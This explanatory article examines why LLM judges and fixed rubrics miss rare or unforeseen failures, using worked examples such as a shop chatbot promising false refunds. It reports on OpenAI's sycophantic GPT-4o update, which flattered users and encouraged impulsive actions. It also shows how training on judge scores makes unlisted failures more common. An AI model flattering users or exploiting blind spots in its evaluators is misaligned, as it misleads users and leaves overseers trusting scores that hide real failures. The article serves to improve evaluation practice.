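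Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97, and 5% of outputs are failures. It flags 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 6.85% of the outputs. The formula gives (0.0685 − 0.03)/0.77 = 5%, the true failure rate.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers used these two rates to apply the correction to its results on 65,704 pairs.

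Too few labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one set of films, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Even with plenty of labels, correcting the judge's estimate may be less precise than just counting failures in the human-labelled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when each approach is better for the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85 before the judge can help. At 0.9, the judge helps only if the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%, so it doesn't help when the rate is 5%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested did better than human labels alone, although Claude Opus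 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was enough to do better than human labels alone.

### New failures disappear from the corrected rate

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works if failures become more or less common, as long as this assumption holds. But it can stop working if the kinds of failure change.

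Take the same judge and the same true failure rate of 5%, but suppose that two of the five percentage points are a new kind of failure. The judge doesn't recognise it and flags it no more often than acceptable outputs. For 10,000 outputs, the numbers would be:

| Kind of output | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| New failures | 200 | 3% | 6 |
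| Acceptable outputs | 9,500 | 3% | 285 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5.31% | 531 |

The developer measured the sensitivity of 0.8 on known failures, so the corrected rate is

$$\pi = \frac{0.0531 + 0.97 - 1}{0.8 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.0231}{0.77} = 0.03$$

The result is 3%, exactly the rate of known failures, because the formula counts the new failures as acceptable outputs. The uncorrected 5.31% is closer to the true rate, but only because the false alarms happen to make up for the missed failures.

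The judge's real sensitivity is now 246 out of 500, or 0.492. The formula would return 5% with this figure, but the developer can't know the sensitivity without labels for the new failures. Running the judge on more outputs wouldn't help. If the developer had labelled 200 known failures and 2,000 acceptable outputs, the 95% confidence interval for a very large test set would be about 2% to 4%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

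A judge's error rates can change just because it evaluates a different model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions and measured its quality with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's.

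A low J magnifies errors because the formula divides by it. At a J of 0.77, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes 1.3 points in the corrected rate, but at 0.09 it becomes about 11. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying error rates measured on one model's answers to both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. He recommends measuring J separately for each model before reusing old labels.

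*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that this can happen even if the prompts stay the same, because a new system may answer in a style that the judge over- or underrates. It proposes labelling some of the new system's outputs and checking whether the corrected scores are still right on average. If they aren't, the developer has to recalibrate the judge or stop reporting absolute scores. Giving more weight to old labels that resemble the new outputs takes less new labelling. But this requires the old labels to cover the new cases, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains, so it can't correct for a kind of failure that has no labels.

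Which outputs people label also matters. In the example, only 6 of the 531 outputs the judge flagged (1.1%) are new failures, compared with 2% of all outputs, so people who review only flagged outputs would find new failures less often than people who read outputs at random. Random reading is also slow, since 100 outputs would contain about two new failures on average and none 13% of the time. Reviewers would also need permission to mark problems that the rubric doesn't list.

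## How can a judge correlate well with people and still miss a failure?

A correlation coefficient summarizes how closely a judge's scores track human ratings across all the outputs. If the judge is completely wrong about one output in a hundred, the coefficient still depends mostly on the other 99.

### A failure in 1% of replies

Suppose people and an LLM judge both score the replies of a shop's chatbot from 1 to 5. Both sets of scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and their Pearson correlation is 0.60. Then, in 1% of its replies, the chatbot starts to promise refunds that the shop doesn't offer. People who know the shop's policy give these replies a 1. The judge doesn't have the policy, so it gives them a 4.5 for being clear and polite.

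A judge can also miss mistakes that it shares with the chatbot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a judge model's own answers to grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider.

Pearson's r is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. For the ordinary replies, the covariance is 0.60 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384, and each variance is 0.8² = 0.64. Let ε be the share of replies with the new failure. On these, the human score is 3 points below the old mean and the judge's is 0.5 above it, so for all replies together

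$$\text{cov} = (1-\varepsilon)\,0.384 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(-3)(0.5)$$

$$\text{var}_{\text{human}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,0.64 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(-3)^2$$

$$\text{var}_{\text{judge}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,0.64 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(0.5)^2$$

With ε = 0.01, these come to 0.3653, 0.7227 and 0.6361, which gives

$$r = \frac{0.3653}{\sqrt{0.7227 \times 0.6361}} \approx 0.54$$

The judge missed every new failure, but its correlation dropped by only 0.06. The next table adds two judges that give the new failures a 1, as people do. One of them is less accurate on ordinary replies, where its correlation is 0.50.

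| Share of new failures | Judge that misses them all | Judge that catches them all | Less accurate judge that catches them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

If the failure occurs in one reply in a thousand, a judge that misses every case has a higher correlation with human ratings (0.59) than a less accurate judge that catches them all (0.51). A developer who picks the judge with the highest correlation will therefore choose the one that misses the failure.

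A correlation also has sampling error. With 300 rated replies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.52 to 0.67, so a developer could easily mistake a drop to 0.54 for chance. Spearman's ρ falls even less, from about 0.58 to 0.56 if the ordinary scores are normally distributed, because a score of 1 counts as last place however far it is below the others.

Obvious failures can hide the drop. If another 5% of the replies are gibberish, and people and the judge both give them a 1, the correlation rises to about 0.72, higher than the original 0.60, even though the judge still misses all the false refund promises. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) described a similar problem with translation metrics, where a few systems much worse than the rest could radically change the conclusion about a metric.

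### Agreement corrected for chance

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is a stricter test than correlation or raw agreement (the percentage of matching verdicts). Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those passed a second test based on kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement for all 21 judge models.

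But kappa, like a correlation, gives each output the same weight, so a rare new kind of failure barely changes it. Suppose 10% of outputs are failures of a familiar kind, and a judge flags 80% of these and 3% of everything else. Its kappa is about 0.75. If another 1% of outputs are a new kind of failure, which the judge flags at the same 3% rate as acceptable outputs, kappa falls to about 0.71.

### Failures that the validation set doesn't contain

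These examples assume that people have rated enough outputs to include the failure. If it occurs once in 1,000 outputs, the chance that 300 randomly chosen outputs contain at least one case is

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26$$

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, a random sample of 300 will contain no cases of it about three times in four, and the judge's correlation with people will come entirely from other outputs. A sample needs about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. One case is too few to estimate how often the judge catches the failure. If the judge misses a single case among 300 outputs, the expected correlation drops from 0.60 to 0.58.

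A failure can be absent from a sample and still happen many times a day in use. If none of n randomly chosen outputs has a certain fault, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 300 outputs, that limit is 1%. A chatbot that writes 10,000 replies a day could therefore produce up to 100 such failures daily even if a sample of 300 had none.

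If a developer collected the validation set before a failure existed, the set contains no cases of it, and a larger sample from the same period wouldn't help. New failures can appear after the developer updates the chatbot or when customers start using it for something new.

### Lower correlations for better systems

The quality of the outputs also affects the correlation. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 100 summaries from each of 12 systems in SummEval. For each system, the researchers calculated the average human score and the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, then correlated these two lists of 12 numbers. A result near zero would mean that the judge matches human ratings about equally well for good and bad systems.

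When ChatGPT and GPT-4 judged summaries, they agreed less with people on most criteria when the summaries were better. With ChatGPT, Spearman's ρ between a system's quality and the judge's agreement with people was −0.81 for consistency and −0.75 for fluency, but only −0.04 for coherence. With GPT-4, it was −0.84 for fluency and −0.96 for relevance. Shen and colleagues warn that 12 systems are a small sample.

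They suggest biases in the judge models as a likely cause, but part of the effect may be arithmetic. On consistency, the best systems averaged above 4.7 out of 5, so their human scores can't have varied much. In the chatbot example, if the human scores' standard deviation halved from 0.8 to 0.4, the correlation would fall from 0.60 to 0.35 even if the judge's errors stayed the same size. ROUGE mostly didn't show the pattern, but its correlations were already so low that they had little room to fall.

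Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, found a similar drop for translation. They measured how well metrics agreed with human scores across several translations of the same sentence, first using translations of any quality and then only those without major errors. For English to German, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.20 for COMET, a metric trained on human ratings. It fell only from 0.46 to 0.37 for GEMBA-MQM, a judge based on GPT-4, which had the highest correlation of any metric on the translations without major errors. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that these translations often have nearly the same human score, which makes them hard to rank.

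A current model may well judge good summaries better than the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did, but it would face the same problem. As summarization systems improve, their remaining failures make up a smaller share of the outputs, and ratings of the rest differ less.

### When the raters disagree

A judge can look better than it is when it is compared with human raters who disagree. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a program that assigns labels at random. If two people disagree about an item with two possible labels, a random label always matches one of them, so the program agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Its weakness only becomes obvious on items where the people agree.

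They therefore recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. In MNLI, one of their datasets, five people labeled each pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the raters and 0.72 between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's, so Claude seemed to do as well as a person. On the most disputed 16% of items, Claude seemed to do much better, with an alpha of 0.37 against 0.04 among the raters. But on the 58% where all five raters agreed, Claude's alpha was 0.83, compared with 1 among the raters.

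The last comparison is unfair to Claude. The researchers picked these items because all five raters agreed, so the raters' score had to be 1, and a sixth person would probably have scored below 1 too. But on 11% of these items, Claude chose a different label from the one all five people chose. These cases are worth reading one by one, because disagreement among the raters can't explain them.

Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed the original G-Eval scores on SummEval. On the 12% of summaries where all three experts gave the same score for coherence, G-Eval's Spearman correlation with them was 0.61, but alpha was only 0.25. Unlike Spearman correlation, alpha also falls when a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low, so G-Eval ranked these summaries fairly well but often gave them the wrong score.

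Another judge in the same study, Mistral Large, had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the experts' median scores for coherence. But it never gave a summary a 1, and hardly ever a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. A developer who rejected only summaries scored 1 would have rejected none, and couldn't have known this from the correlation.

A judge can even agree with people more than they agree with each other, because it exaggerates the differences between models. *EuroExec* found that DeepSeek v4-Pro did this, rating the best models higher than the human experts did and the worst models lower. This can raise the correlation if the judge widens the gaps between models without also widening the random variation in scores among each model's answers. Stretching every score by the same factor would leave the correlation unchanged.

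### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Two ratings can differ without either being wrong. A rater may think that a sarcastic comment could reasonably count as toxic or as harmless, but have to answer "yes" or "no". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. When in doubt, one person may usually choose "yes" and another "no". A judge that shares the raters' habit will agree with them more often than one that doesn't, even if both judges understand the comments equally well.

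Guerdan and colleagues compared five judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the raters' most common answer, so the usual method would have selected it. The researchers then assumed a 30% probability that a rater who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. Under this assumption, Claude made the same decision as people to allow or block a comment in 55% of cases, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, the best judge.

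This result depends heavily on the assumed probability. At 20% or less, Claude was the best judge by both methods. Mistral Small's agreement with people rose from 6% at a probability of zero to 100% at a probability of 40%, as you would expect from a judge that calls almost every comment toxic. Such a judge would be useless as a filter, but the example still shows that a developer can't choose between judges without knowing what the raters meant by "no".

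Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters an option such as "maybe", or letting them tick every answer they consider reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

### How many raters an item needs

Researchers usually combine several ratings into a majority label, which can remove a failure from the human data. Suppose 30% of people would notice that a medical answer leaves out an important warning. If three people rate the answer, there is about a 22% chance that at least two of them notice. In the other 78% of cases, the majority label is "acceptable", and a judge that also misses the omission is scored as correct.

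Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. Using datasets in which many people had rated the same texts, they simulated comparisons of two models with different total numbers of ratings. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for a reliable comparison on at least one metric, but this almost always took more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty of Google Research say the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics.

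The best split between items and raters depends on the aim. According to Korn and Welty, extra items help more than extra raters for measuring how often a model matches the majority. Only extra raters can capture the range of opinions.

These studies compare models, and a search for rare failures would need a different plan. With ten raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover 100 outputs, which have about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. With one rater per item, the same number of ratings covers 1,000 outputs and the chance is 63%, but a single rater may overlook the failure. A developer could have one person read each output and ask more people only about outputs that seem doubtful. This saves ratings but can't catch a failure that the first reader missed.

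### What correlation is good for

Someone who uses correlation might reply that it was never meant to find rare failures. Gao and colleagues describe its two main uses as comparing two evaluators and ranking a larger set. They tested 12 correlation measures. Pearson's r over all outputs, the measure used in the chatbot example, was the best at telling evaluators apart and gave the most stable rankings when they split the data in half.

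A judge that correlates well with human ratings is useful for ranking systems by typical quality. In the study by Shen and colleagues, ChatGPT agreed with people on which of two systems was better, or that they were tied, in about 89% of 66 pairs, averaged over the four criteria. Agreement fell to 64% for the 11 pairs with the closest human scores. GPT-4's agreement with people similarly fell on closely matched chatbots in MT-Bench.

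Averaging human ratings can hide rare failures too. If 1% of a chatbot's replies drop from an average score of 4 to a 1, its average human rating falls only from 4 to 3.97. Someone who wants to know which of two chatbots usually writes better replies can reasonably ignore that difference, but ignoring it is a bad idea if the 1% includes dangerous medical advice. Replacing the judge with people therefore doesn't solve the problem unless someone also looks at the individual failures.

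### Measuring sensitivity for each type of failure

For rare failures, the judge's sensitivity to each type is a more useful figure. Combining the types can hide one that the judge misses. If a judge catches 171 of 190 familiar failures and none of 10 new ones, its overall sensitivity is 85.5%, even though its sensitivity to the new type is 0%.

If a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 outputs, a developer would need to check about 50,000 random outputs to find 50 cases. The developer can instead build a targeted test set by collecting cases from complaints or writing the failure into good outputs. If the judge flags 40 of 50 such cases, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The test set also needs acceptable outputs that resemble the failures, such as replies that state the shop's real refund policy. Without them, a judge that flags everything would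 get a perfect score. The share of failures in the test set is artificial, but if the cases resemble real ones, the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the set can be used in the formula for correcting a judged failure rate.

Testing whether a judge recognises flawless outputs can also reveal mistakes that a correlation hides. Agrawal and colleagues tested which translations each metric rated as error-free. GEMBA-MQM did best overall, but it often reported no errors in GPT-4 translations where people had marked some.

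*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured the sensitivity of an automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for restaurant and café brands. An analyst read whole transcripts, and the researchers compared the problems found with those the check had caught. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems (22%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects, so its sensitivity to such defects was probably below 14%.

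These figures reveal little about what the LLM judge noticed, because the final check didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In one set, the check passed all 220 conversations, although the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. Zhang and colleagues sorted these notes by keyword, which shows what the judge objected to but not how often it was right. They also rate how likely the judge is to catch different types of defect, from "medium" for an invented statistic to almost none for losing track of what the customer had agreed to. These ratings are in words, without a measured sensitivity for each type.

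But nobody can write 50 test cases for an unknown failure, and a test set built from past complaints leaves out problems that customers didn't notice or report. Zhang and colleagues could count the 23 defects the check missed only because people had read the transcripts without relying on what it flagged.

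## Why does a fixed rubric miss failures its authors did not foresee?

An LLM judge could pass the shop chatbot's false refund promises for several reasons. The rubric may have no criterion about promises. It may only require "appropriate" replies, and the judge may count any polite reply as appropriate. Or the rubric may clearly forbid false promises, and the judge may pass them anyway, even with the refund policy in its prompt. A developer who can't tell whether a criterion is missing, vague or misapplied may fix the wrong thing, for example by adding a criterion that the judge fails to apply.

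### Criteria that people find by reading outputs

Even people who know a task well have trouble listing all their criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who had built LLM applications write tests for an LLM's outputs. The LLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to pick up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without listing hashtags.

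The participants used a tool called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. EvalGen has GPT-4 suggest pass/fail criteria, then write several checks for each one, either as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the participant marks outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these marks.

Eight of the nine participants were pleased with GPT-4's suggestions. But as they read more outputs, five wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of. One participant who started by grading found rules that weren't in the original prompt. Another, who started with the criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

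The same five people also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every entity to be a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most were. Shankar and colleagues call both kinds of change criteria drift.

Adding a criterion means someone has noticed a failure the old list left out. Relaxing "every" to "most" is harder to interpret, because the original rule may have been too strict, or the participants may have lowered their standard to match what the model could produce.

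Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because the criteria depended on the outputs. A study of nine people working for 40 minutes is too small and too short to establish this. Criteria might stop changing after a few hundred outputs from the same system, although a new version could make them change again. But the study shows that experienced developers, with GPT-4's help, can accept a list of criteria and then find gaps in it within the hour.

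The researchers also tested EvalGen on 84 summaries of calls between doctors and patients, with three criteria covering length, required information and personal details. The resulting checks caught only a third of the 27 bad outputs. They may have missed the rest because the criteria didn't cover those failures or because the checks themselves were faulty, and this figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

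### How OpenAI missed a sycophantic update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of checks before a release:

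| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff use the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Not reported separately |
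| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it, but none of the checks before release specifically measured it. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made this work part of its release process.

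The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem, although some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision.

Neither this account nor OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions an LLM judge. Some of the offline evaluations may have used one, but the case is evidence only that a large set of tests can miss a failure that none of them checks for.

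The case also shows a risk in validating a judge against human ratings. The users in the A/B test apparently liked the update, so a judge that favoured flattering replies might have correlated better with ratings like theirs than one that penalised such replies.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, let some volunteers try models early, and block releases over issues such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good. The new evaluations cover only sycophancy, so OpenAI would have to rely on the other changes to find the next failure it has no evaluation for.

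### Words that can mean several things

A rubric can contain the right word and still miss a failure if the judge applies the word in a different sense from the one the rubric's authors intended. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate meanings and an LLM picks one without the discussion people would normally have about its meaning.

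A term in a rubric can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague because, even after someone specifies emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular reply is harmful enough to count. A definition in the rubric can resolve the ambiguity, but the judge still has to decide the borderline cases.

Suppose a developer validates a judge on 500 chatbot replies, 40 of which contain physically dangerous advice. The judge classifies only physically dangerous replies as harmful, and it agrees with the human raters on every reply. The raters also consider emotional harm, but none of the 500 replies contain any, so the validation can't reveal the difference. If the chatbot later starts to make lonely users feel guilty for ending a conversation, the judge will pass those replies.

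Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that people also routinely settle on one meaning. But an LLM can apply its choice to millions of texts, and there is usually no procedure for challenging it. They cite a study in which several judge models applied the principles Anthropic wrote for its models. The judges often disagreed, and in 85% of scenarios they disagreed on what counts as a benefit to humanity.

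That study suggests making the rules more precise until the judges agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that agreement could be worse than disagreement, because it would hide that the judges had all chosen the same debatable meaning. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it would fit the Rwandan study, in which five judges gave almost every answer a perfect score for demographic bias and the doctors didn't.

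### Full marks for every lesson

A criterion can also be so easy to satisfy that it no longer separates good outputs from mediocre ones. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using LLMs to write math and science activities for schools. The simplest used a single short prompt. In the second, several AI agents each did one step of the work, and in the third, three agents wrote drafts and criticised each other's.

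An LLM judge scored 120 activities on four criteria from an established rubric for course design. It gave all 120 full marks for alignment with the learning objectives and for active learning. A second rubric with 17 criteria didn't solve the problem, as average totals ranged from 65.5 to 67.8, apparently out of 68.

Twenty teachers also rated activities with the four-criterion rubric and wrote comments. They praised the discussing agents' activities for their creativity and ready-to-use worksheets. They said the single-prompt handouts needed editing and some of the step-by-step agents' lessons were generic. The rubric has no criterion for creativity or finished worksheets, so the judge was not instructed to score either.

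The judge also missed a difference on a criterion that the rubric did include. Active learning was the only criterion on which the teachers' scores differed significantly between the systems (p = 0.014), but the judge gave every activity full marks for it.

The teachers are not a reliable standard either. Their agreement on the rubric was slightly below chance, with a κ of −0.016, and the researchers didn't count how many teachers made each comment. And despite the ceiling, the judge's average totals put the three systems in the same order as the teachers' did:

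| How the activity was written | Teachers' average, out of 11 | Judge's average, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents discussing drafts | 10.05 | 10.6 |
| Single prompt | 9.55 | 10.2 |
| Agents working step by step | 9.05 | 10.1 |

Three systems would end up in the same order by luck one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the judge can rank them. Even if it can, when every lesson gets full marks on a criterion, the score won't show that a new version is slightly worse, because it drops only once a lesson is bad enough to lose a mark.

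### Clear criteria, wrong verdicts

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately LLM judges apply individual criteria. In each of its 3,486 items, the judge gets an instruction, a model's answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. People wrote or checked all the criteria.

To label the items, the researchers first had four LLM judges check all the criteria for an answer at once. They dropped every criterion on which the four agreed and had the judges recheck the rest one at a time. Items on which the judges now agreed went into the EASY set. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, then judged the remaining items. Those on which the two models agreed became the HARD set, and the researchers dropped the others.

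The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on criteria the answer meets and its accuracy on criteria the answer doesn't meet. A judge that always outputs "yes" would get 50%.

| Judge | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
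| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

On the HARD items, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did little better than guessing. The researchers selected these items because they caused disagreement, so they are not typical cases. The labels are also imperfect, since people agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 160. o3 has an advantage because it helped to label the HARD set. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

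The selection also hides mistakes that all the judges share. If all four passed a bad answer in the first round, the criterion never entered the benchmark. If they did so in the second round, their mistake became the correct label in the EASY set. RubricEval is therefore a good test of criteria on which judges disagree, but it reveals little about failures that no judge recognises.

Pan and colleagues list five types of criteria that were difficult for most judges: staying on topic, format, general quality, completing the task and keeping to a role. Most of these leave room for interpretation, so they may be further examples of vagueness. Format is a clearer case of misapplication. GPT-4o did worst on another formal requirement, putting things in a specified order, with a plain accuracy of 61%. Another judge, gpt-oss-120b, reached 95% on the same type, so the criteria can't have been too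 unclear to apply.

The way a developer runs the judge also makes a large difference. On a sample of items from both sets, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was:

| | Verdict only | Reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one prompt | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| One criterion per prompt | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Checking each criterion separately is more accurate but takes more calls. The instructions that Pan and colleagues collected had almost five criteria each on average, so they would need about five times as many.

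A more basic problem is that a judge may barely use the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), unrelated to the similarly titled paper by Zheng and colleagues, tests this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers by Gemma and LLaMA. The small model Mistral 7B rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite, so a judge that follows them should reverse its verdict. The judge did so for only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% of those with LLaMA.

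Imperfect reversals could explain some of this. If "recommends seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both versions, and the judge is right to keep its verdict. But the researchers checked the rewritten criteria by hand, and only a large number of such cases could explain the results. The judge may often have relied on its general impression of the answer. If so, adding a criterion for a newly discovered failure might change few of its verdicts.

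### Training a model on the judge's scores

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that G-Eval's criteria may have to adapt to each user's intentions and preferences, since users now give models free-form instructions. They also warn that a model trained on the judge's scores may overfit to its criteria.

This kind of training can make an unlisted failure more common. In the earlier example of the shop's chatbot, 1% of replies promised false refunds. The judge gave these a 4.5, while its scores for ordinary replies had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Suppose the chatbot now writes two replies to each message, and the developer trains it on the one the judge scores higher. If the ordinary scores are normally distributed, a false promise beats an ordinary reply about 73% of the time. The share of false promises among the chosen replies is then

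$$2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.73 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.015$$

False promises have increased from 1% to 1.5% of the examples the chatbot learns from. If people had chosen the better replies, the share would have dropped to about 0.01%, because a false promise would be chosen only over another false promise.

Meanwhile, the judge scores the chosen replies about 0.45 points higher than the average reply. Part of this gain is real, because the judge's scores correlate with quality. But a developer who tests the newly trained chatbot with the same judge and rubric will see only the improvement.

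Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, although the signal came from users. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

### Can a broad criterion catch unlisted failures?

A developer could add a broad criterion, such as "flag anything harmful", to cover failures that nobody has listed. Two cases offer some support for this idea. Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that the model's behaviour was off, even though they weren't specifically looking for sycophancy. The LLM judge in the restaurant-ordering study also noted many suspected bugs that the final check let through, though some may have been false alarms.

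But broad criteria are usually vague, and judge models disagreed a lot when applying Anthropic's general principles. The loss of accuracy may be modest. On RubricEval's criteria about general quality, three of four judges were roughly 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than on all criteria together, and the fourth, GPT-4o, was slightly more accurate. However, those criteria still specified which quality to look for, which "anything harmful" does not.

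A broad criterion also can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks, such as the shop's refund policy.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 20 of 10,000 replies contain an unlisted failure, and a judge with a broad criterion flags half of these and 5% of the acceptable replies. It flags 10 failures and 499 acceptable replies, so only about 2% of the flags are correct. The overall flag rate of about 5% is therefore almost useless for estimating how common the failure is.

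The flags can still help people decide which replies to read. The 509 flagged replies contain 10 failures, while 509 randomly chosen replies would contain about one. This only works if the judge detects the failure at least some of the time. A broad criterion is therefore useful for finding problems, but an absence of flags doesn't show that there are no problems.

### Do fixed rubrics keep results comparable?

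A stronger argument for a fixed rubric is that it makes results comparable over time. If the criteria change between March and June, a higher score in June may come from a better system or from an easier rubric. The two participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns would have seen higher scores without any change in the outputs.

A fixed rubric isn't enough if the judge changes, because updates to an LLM can make results inconsistent, as Liu and colleagues warn. *Who Drifted* (2026) switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Gemini 3.5 Flash and rescored the same items. Average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion and dataset. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is a rise of about 0.1 to 0.3 points, which a developer could easily mistake for progress.

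Differences between judges from different model families or generations can be much larger. Pan and colleagues had three judges check the same answers against the same criteria. GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the criteria as met, and GPT-4o marked 80%. When the judges checked each criterion separately and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

A developer can detect such shifts by keeping a set of old outputs with human ratings and having every new judge score them.

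A score can become less meaningful even when the judge and rubric stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) defines "judge drift" as a loss of agreement between an unchanged judge and the standard people intend it to apply, for example because users behave differently or the application's rules have changed. A system that averages 4.2 in both March and June did equally well on the rubric's criteria in both months. It may still have become worse if its worst failures in June are ones the rubric leaves out.

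Developers can cover new failures and keep scores comparable by leaving the old criteria unchanged and reporting each new one as a separate score. If they have saved outputs from earlier versions, they can also have the judge apply the new criterion to those, to check whether the failure is new or had gone unnoticed.

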